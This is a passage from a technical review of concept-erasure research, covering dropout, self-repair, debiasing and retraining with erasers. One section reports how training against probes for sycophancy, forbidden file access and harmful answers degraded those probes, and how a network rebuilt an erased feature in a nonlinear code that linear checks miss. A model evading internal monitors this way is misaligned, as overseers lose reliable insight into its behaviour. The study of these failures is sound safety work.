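| 0.4 | 2 | 64.2 | −0.27% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 51.2 | −0.57% |

More dropout made rounding slightly more harmful but barely changed the number of outliers. Other choices mattered more. With weight decay at 0.01, switching from one 16-bit number format to another during training raised the number of outliers from 0 to 8. Longer training may also matter, because a fully trained 6-billion-parameter model with the same settings as the first row had 7 outliers.

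The counts depend on how an outlier is defined. With a fixed threshold instead of the adaptive one, all four dropout runs had none. Ahmadian and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the number of outliers and the damage from rounding, so their number may not be what matters. Still, this is the best evidence available, and it gives little reason to attribute GPT-Neo's extreme direction to the absence of dropout.

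### Editing models that differ in dropout

Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to an erasure experiment on matched models. They trained BERT, Pythia 160M and Pythia 1.4B with dropout rates from 0 to 0.3, keeping the data and other settings the same within each set. The models without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also gave worse results than using none.

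They then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. They took statements of the form subject, relation, object, swapped the objects around, and trained an editor to make the model give the new answers. They tested each edit on rewordings of the same statement.

They used two editors, MEND and ReFT. MEND trains a small network to convert the gradient from one fact into an update to the model's weights that leaves other facts unchanged. ReFT keeps the weights fixed and changes activations within a small subspace, in this case four directions at each of four layers. With enough training, MEND worked better on the models without dropout, and the difference was statistically significant over five seeds. ReFT worked about equally well with and without dropout.

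Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of each fact, so a weight edit misses some, but they didn't look for the copies. The models without dropout were also better language models, which could make them easier to edit for reasons unrelated to extra copies.

The ReFT result, which showed no effect of dropout, is more relevant to concept erasure because ReFT also edits a few directions in the activations. But it is only weak evidence against spare copies, since a strong enough edit can override old copies without removing them, while erasure has to remove them all. A fact about one person may also be stored differently from a property like gender, which affects a large share of sentences.

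### Reading from more coordinates

In an older experiment, dropout spread importance more evenly over the coordinates of word vectors, as the linear calculation predicts. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained small networks on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, using pretrained word vectors with 50 coordinates. They measured each coordinate's importance by setting it alone to zero and recording how much the network's confidence in the right answer changed.

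The results for GloVe vectors are the most informative. Without dropout, one coordinate dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained the network, a second one became dominant. When they removed both, the retrained network used most of the others and performed just as well. Adding dropout sharply reduced the influence of the two dominant coordinates on most tasks, even when neither had been removed. The exception was predicting word frequency, which correlates with both coordinates.

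So dropout leads a network to use more of the redundant coordinates in its input. But the retraining experiment shows that this redundancy was already in the GloVe vectors, so the result isn't evidence that dropout makes a language model create new copies of a concept. Li and colleagues also deleted coordinates rather than directions, and a concept spread evenly over 50 coordinates can still lie along one direction.

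### Compensation without dropout or copies

Language models can often make up for the loss of one of their parts, and researchers first suspected dropout as the cause here too. They disabled certain attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another, in the smallest GPT-2 and found that other heads took over the same job. They suggested that GPT-2 had learned to do this because dropout had repeatedly disabled parts of it during training.

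In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for a baseball player's sport, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. Later layers partly compensated, restoring about 70% of the lost support for the original answer when the replaced output was in the middle of the network.

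McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves the dropout explanation. It shows that compensation can arise without dropout, but not whether dropout would have made it stronger, because they didn't compare the model with a matching one trained with dropout. They speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network by itself, acting as a natural dropout, but they didn't test this.

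Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. All the models showed some self-repair, meaning they partly compensated for the disabled head, so self-repair occurs in families trained with and without dropout. Its strength varied so much from token to token that little can be inferred about dropout from the differences between families.

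Their account of the mechanisms matters more for erasure, because two of them involve no spare copies.

The first is normalisation. Before predicting, a transformer divides the final activation by a measure of its size. Disabling a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger, including the remaining support for the right answer. By a rough estimate, this offsets 30% of a head's direct contribution in many layers. An eraser that sets a large coordinate to zero could have the same effect. Setting the coordinate to its median, as in the GPT-2 experiment, should mostly avoid this.

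The second is that disabling a head can also remove a later layer's response to it. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the right word and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher disables the head, the later layer no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. It looks as if a backup has restored 0.7, even though no other part of the model had a copy of the head's information.

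A small change in a model's output after erasure is therefore poor evidence that the concept survives elsewhere. This applies to GPT-2, where the 24 layers after the edit could compensate for it. The self-repair studies didn't refit probes to check for surviving information.

### Dropout as a remedy for bias

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) used extra dropout to reduce gender bias in BERT Large. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, they reasoned that attention strengthens associations between words and that dropout interrupts it. They raised the dropout rate to 0.15 for attention weights and 0.20 for other activations. If dropout spread gender over more directions, one might instead expect it to make gender bias harder to remove.

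Several associations became much weaker. One test measures whether a model is more likely to link "she" to a profession if more women work in it. The correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.10. In another, the model fills in blanks in sentences about named people, and the average number of answers associated with one gender fell from 3.4 to 0.7 per template. Ordinary performance at matching pronouns to people also fell, from 0.93 to 0.88. Dropout did not change the measure of gender bias on Bias in Bios, which stayed at 0.29.

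*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) didn't find a benefit for gender on two other tests. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) measures whether a model's representations of men and women lie closer to stereotypical words, with 0 meaning no association. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one, so an unbiased model would score 50%. The table also includes INLP and a method that trains the model on text with gendered words swapped.

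| Model | Treatment | SEAT, average effect | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | none | 0.620 | 60.3% |
| BERT base | extra dropout | 0.765 | 60.7% |
| BERT base | swapped words | 0.722 | 59.6% |
| BERT base | INLP | 0.204 | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 small | none | 0.113 | 62.7% |
| GPT-2 small | extra dropout | 0.476 | 63.4% |
| GPT-2 small | swapped words | 0.480 | 64.0% |
| GPT-2 small | INLP | 0.119 | 60.2% |

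GPT-2's bias on SEAT quadrupled after training with extra dropout, but the dropout is probably not the cause. Swapping words had almost exactly the same effect, and both treatments included an extra round of training on Wikipedia. The comparison lacks a control model that received the extra training at its usual dropout rate. Meade and colleagues also doubt SEAT's reliability for GPT-2, because the original model showed no statistically significant gender bias on it.

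None of these tests measures how many directions gender occupies. A model can stop associating nurses with women while still clearly representing "she" as female, and a gender probe would be as accurate as before. The results conflict on whether dropout reduces bias, and they don't show whether it makes gender harder to erase.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have applied INLP, R-LACE and LEACE to models that differ only in dropout. The experiment would take little compute, because Liu and colleagues have released their models. Models of the same size have the same width, so the same number of texts would be enough to fit an eraser for each.

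1. Take Pythia 160M at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, with at least three training runs per rate, training new ones where needed. Models with dropout learn more slowly, so compare them both after equal training and at equal language-modelling loss.
2. Record activations with dropout switched off, and split the texts three ways as in any fair comparison.
3. Remove one direction with each method, and also run INLP until a refitted linear probe reaches the baseline.
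4. Measure leakage with linear and nonlinear probes, then run the remaining layers and measure how much the model's preference for the right pronoun changes. Include random edits of the same rank and size.
5. Repeat everything on Pythia 1.4B to see whether any effect of dropout depends on model size.

It would also help to measure directly how widely the concept is spread over coordinates. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that outliers don't dominate, and let Dᵢ be the mean difference on coordinate i. The effective number of coordinates is

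(Σ Dᵢ²)² / Σ Dᵢ⁴

This number is 1 if the means differ on only one coordinate and k if they differ equally on k coordinates. Sampling error adds small differences on every coordinate, which inflates the number, so the sample has to be large.

The linear calculation predicts this number will rise with the dropout rate. If dropout creates copies with unequal noise, INLP should need more rounds in models trained with more dropout. If it creates copies that only nonlinear probes can read, an MLP should recover more gender information from those models after LEACE. If it mainly makes later layers depend on several coordinates at once, probe accuracy could be the same at every rate, but deleting the classifier's direction would change the pronouns less in models trained with more dropout.

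## Fine-tuning and training with erasure

An eraser's effect can depend on when a researcher uses it. If training has already finished, the effect depends only on the kind of activations that training produced. If the model trains further after the erasure, it may learn the concept again, and if it trains with the eraser switched on, it may learn to work around the eraser.

### Erasing at an early checkpoint

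Early in training, neural networks rely mostly on simple statistics of their inputs. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first use statistics such as means and covariances, and only later higher-order ones.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this by editing images. They shifted the images in one class just enough to match the mean and covariance of another class, then showed them to partly trained networks. After 1,024 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the other class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of training.

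For text, the same paper proves that statistics of order k correspond to the frequencies of combinations of up to k tokens. A concept that a single word reveals, such as gender in "she", is therefore first-order. The praise in "not bad" depends on both words together, so it is second-order.

Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia models on text generated from single-token frequencies alone. The models' predictions improved until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, then got worse until about step 1,024. They then improved beyond their earlier best as the models learned to use patterns from earlier in the same text. The early rise and fall took place within the first 1% of Pythia's 143,000 training steps and appeared at every size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

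These experiments didn't use erasers, but they suggest that erasing gender with LEACE should remove a larger share of gender's influence on the output at an early checkpoint than in the finished model. If an early checkpoint responds mainly to averages, its layers behave almost linearly on typical text, so the layers above a linear eraser should be poor at using whatever the eraser leaves behind.

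Nonlinear probes may still recover an erased feature at early checkpoints. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) linearly erased a feature from a small network with random weights. A linear probe then recovered nothing, but an MLP recovered the feature with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes can therefore be large before training starts. Training gives later layers the ability to use the nonlinear information.

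### Erasing after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning appears to build on linear structure already in the model. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models arbitrary new facts based on old ones. For example, they assigned an animal to each continent, such as the crab to Europe. Without mentioning continents, they fine-tuned a model to answer "crab" for Paris, then asked it for Munich's animal. A model can only get this right by connecting Munich with Paris through something it already knows.

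They repeated this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how accurately a linear probe could read each relation's original answers from the activations. Within each model, this accuracy correlated with success on the new facts at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how many answers and examples there were, and how often the names occurred in pretraining text.

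The models' mistakes were also related to the probe's rankings. Of the wrong answers, 21.5% were among the probe's top three, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions. This is still only indirect evidence that the linear structure survives fine-tuning, because they fitted their probes before fine-tuning, not after.

In a more direct test, Fel and colleagues fitted a linear probe for harmful answers, trained the models to prefer harmless answers, and applied the original probe to the new activations. The probe's AUROC went from 0.87 to 0.86 in Mistral 7B and stayed at 0.87 in Llama 3 8B.

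An old eraser may fail even when an old probe still works. In another Mistral run, which used a different reward for harmless answers, the mean difference rotated by about 50 degrees, while the old probe's AUROC fell only to 0.84. An eraser that removes the old mean difference would leave the part of the new mean difference perpendicular to the old one, which is about 77% of the new one's length (sin 50° ≈ 0.77).

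A researcher should therefore refit the eraser after fine-tuning. Even then, it may leave more of the concept in the fine-tuned model than it left in the original, as most nonlinear erasers did in the comparison of frozen and fine-tuned BERT.

### Retraining after neurons are removed

A model can quickly relearn a task after losing the neurons most associated with it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all the neurons by how differently each one responded to place names and other words, and deleted the top half by setting their weights to zero. Then they trained the models on the same task again.

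The table shows F1 scores across all types of name. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model | Neurons removed | Before | After removal | 2 epochs later | 8 epochs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
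| DistilGPT2 | random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

In DistilBERT, the concept returned mainly in earlier layers. The last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%, and layer 5 ended up with the largest share. In a 12-layer GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers. Pruning had removed more neurons from the later layers, so fewer remained there to represent the concept again.

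Neurons that began responding to place names after retraining had often responded to related words before. For example, one neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and later also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

Lo and colleagues' experiment is less informative about erasure than the paper's title suggests. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the models were taught the concept again rather than recovering it by themselves. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons hurt performance more than removing the place-name neurons did, so the drop after the place-name neurons were removed is poor evidence that the researchers had removed the concept.

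Removing neurons also differs from erasing a direction. Suppose the means of two classes differ by (3, 2, 1, 1) across four neurons. Deleting the two most responsive neurons still leaves a difference of (1, 1) on the others, which a refitted probe could use. Erasing the direction (3, 2, 1, 1) removes the whole difference and eliminates only one dimension instead of two. Deleting half of a model's neurons can therefore leave a concept linearly readable while destroying much other information.

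### Training against an adversary

Before the methods in this report existed, researchers often tried to erase a concept by training the model to prevent a classifier from predicting it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that the attribute remained recoverable even when that classifier did no better than chance.

One erasure method trains a small recurrent network to turn each tweet into a vector. One classifier uses the vector to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user. A second classifier, the adversary, is trained to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author. Training improves both classifiers while changing the network so that its vectors make the adversary fail. R-LACE instead edits activations after a network has produced them.

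Afterwards, the researchers froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. The adversary's accuracy in the table is calculated from the differences they report. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary used | Adversary | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
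| Mentions | race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage in the first setting but only 1.6 of 10.1 points for gender. A likely reason the adversary missed the rest is that it had to learn from vectors that kept changing, while the new classifier could learn from fixed ones. The adversary's size doesn't explain the difference, because the new classifier was no larger.

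Overfitting doesn't explain the result either. New classifiers trained on nine-tenths of the tweets used for adversarial training and tested on the remaining tenth scored 58.1% to 64.3%.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen adversarial training with larger adversaries, more weight on the adversary's loss and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced race leakage on the sentiment task from 6.0 to 4.8 points, but ten made the main task impossible to learn. Adding dropout didn't help, and no setting removed the attribute completely.

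### Training with a linear eraser switched on

LEACE and mean projection remove all linear information in one step, but Fel and colleagues show that a network can still get around them if training continues.

Their main test used a small network with seven input features, all independent and Gaussian. The label depended on six ordinary features and one unwanted feature. Using all seven, the best possible accuracy was 79.2%, and without the unwanted one it was 60.8%. The network had a ReLU block below the eraser and another above it, followed by a linear output. (A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.)

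After 10,000 steps of ordinary training, the researchers removed the direction along which the activations covaried with the unwanted feature, which is the equivalent of the mean difference for a continuous feature. They then trained for another 6,000 steps with that direction erased. As in GPT-2, the choice of direction was crucial. Removing a linear probe's direction instead left accuracy at 79%, and a refitted probe recovered the feature perfectly.

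When the eraser removed the correct direction and was then held fixed, the network rebuilt the feature along a different direction. Within 100 steps, a linear probe could recover the feature perfectly and accuracy was back to its maximum. Fitting a new eraser removed the feature again but also lowered accuracy to 42–56% early on, below the 60.8% possible without the feature. The rebuilt feature shared a direction with the ordinary features, so the new eraser damaged those too.

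The outcome changed when the researchers refitted the eraser every 20 steps. For the first few hundred steps, the network kept rebuilding the feature linearly and each refit removed it. By step 800, accuracy stayed within a point of the maximum even immediately after a refit. Late in training, just before a refit, a linear probe recovered little of the feature (R² of 0.12 to 0.27), while an MLP probe recovered nearly all of it (0.95 to 0.96).

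These results held for all five random seeds. In a separate single run, refitting every 20 steps still produced a linear rebuild, and the network switched to a nonlinear code only with refits at least every 10 steps. There is therefore no general rule for how frequent refits must be to cause the switch.

With the upper ReLU block removed, a linear output read the erased activations directly, so the network could not use the nonlinear code. With refits every 20 steps, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. The network kept rebuilding the unwanted feature in directions that the output used for ordinary features, so each refit deleted part of both kinds of feature.

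### Why the network can rebuild the feature

The linear rebuild is a direct result of gradient descent.

1. Once the eraser removes the feature, the network's errors correlate with it.
2. The output layer still reads the ordinary features along some direction **v** that the eraser leaves alone.
3. Gradient descent changes the earlier layers to reduce the error, so they begin to write the unwanted feature along **v** too.

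In a linear version of the network with squared error and a feature independent of the others, the first training step restores η‖**v**‖²β of the feature's original weight β, where η is the step size. This amount is the same whether or not any copy of the feature survived, so even a perfect eraser would not prevent the rebuild.

Refitting the eraser often enough keeps blocking this route, which leaves the slower nonlinear one. Suppose a ReLU unit receives a + b, where a is an ordinary feature and b is the unwanted one. The part of its output that changes sign with b is b/2 + m/2, where

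m = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|)

A linear eraser can remove b/2, but m remains. If a is 2 or −2 and b is 1 or −1, then m is 1 when a and b have the same sign and −1 when they don't. Over all four combinations, m is uncorrelated with b, so neither a linear probe nor a linear output can use m to predict b. A later nonlinear layer that also receives a can compute b from the signs of a and m, as in the four-point example.

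This code develops more slowly because it is useless until a later layer can decode it, and that layer has little to learn from until the code is strong. In the five-seed experiment, the code grew from 8–9% of the activations' size to about 27%.

A pretrained vision model shows a similar gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2 to tell land birds from water birds while LEACE erased the background at layer 9. At that layer, a refitted linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59, and a nonlinear probe had more than 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. But LEACE also leaves nonlinear information in many models that aren't trained further, so this result alone doesn't show that training strengthened the nonlinear encoding.

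### Penalties in larger language models

The same study also trained much larger language models to avoid unwanted behaviour, and linear probes refitted to those models mostly still worked. These runs used penalties or rewards based on a concept's direction instead of an eraser, so the concept could still pass through the network linearly.

The table compares the original probe with a new linear one after training. The scores are AUROC, except Qwen's, which are balanced accuracy. For Qwen, Mistral and Llama, the figures come from the runs that damaged the original probe most. In those runs, training could lower the penalty by changing the activations that the probe read.

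| Model | Concept | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | opening a forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

After a longer run on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. An MLP probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than these, about the same gain as in a model trained without the penalty.

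Unlike the small network, these models show no sign of moving to a nonlinear code. That could be because a penalty still allows the model to encode the concept linearly, because the runs were too short, or because large models behave differently. Only the first explanation follows from the theory, and testing it would require training a large language model with an eraser that is refitted often.

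When the training reward didn't adjust the activations through the probe, the original probe stayed more accurate. In Qwen, it kept a balanced accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90, even though the model almost completely stopped opening the forbidden file. A model can therefore change its behaviour without its internal representation of the concept changing much.

### When erasure during training can work

An eraser is more likely to work if the layers below it cannot change. Fel and colleagues tested this with chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. To measure accuracy, they grouped patients by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain. An ordinary classifier trained on these X-rays was right 33.3% of the time on its worst group. Training on balanced images raised this to 56.0%.

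Removing the drain's direction during training closed most of that gap, even though the classifier wasn't trained on balanced images. The researchers had frozen the image encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top, so the encoder couldn't learn to represent the drain in a new direction, and the classifier couldn't use information about the drain that was encoded nonlinearly.

Stopping training early may also help, mainly when other features can do the same job as the unwanted one. In the linear network with a fixed eraser, if the unwanted feature has a correlation of 0.95 with the ordinary features, the network can recover quickly by relying more on them, before it has fully rebuilt the unwanted feature. If training stops at the right moment, only 2.1% of the extra loss caused by the erasure remains, while reliance on the unwanted feature is at 53% of its original level. For an uncorrelated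 feature, reliance would already be back to 86% when the loss had recovered that far.

Some penalties also make a network discard part of the concept. In one DINOv2 experiment, the penalty was the squared product of an activation's coordinate along the background direction and the output's sensitivity to that coordinate. The network could lower the penalty by no longer using the background or by shrinking the coordinate. The AUROC of newly trained probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and nonlinear probes did at most 0.02 better than linear ones. The penalty therefore removed some of the background information altogether, although plenty remained.

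Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from a language model's activations during fine-tuning. It should work best when training is short, few layers below the edit can change, and the model can do the task with other features. If training is long and every layer can change, the model may rebuild the concept.

A refitted linear probe can detect a concept that the network has rebuilt linearly but may miss one rebuilt nonlinearly. In the small network, Fel and colleagues distinguished the two by applying a fresh eraser and comparing the network's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible without the concept. A network that still exceeds this limit must be using the concept nonlinearly. The limit is unknown for most language tasks, but a model trained on data in which the concept doesn't help with the task could provide an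 estimate.
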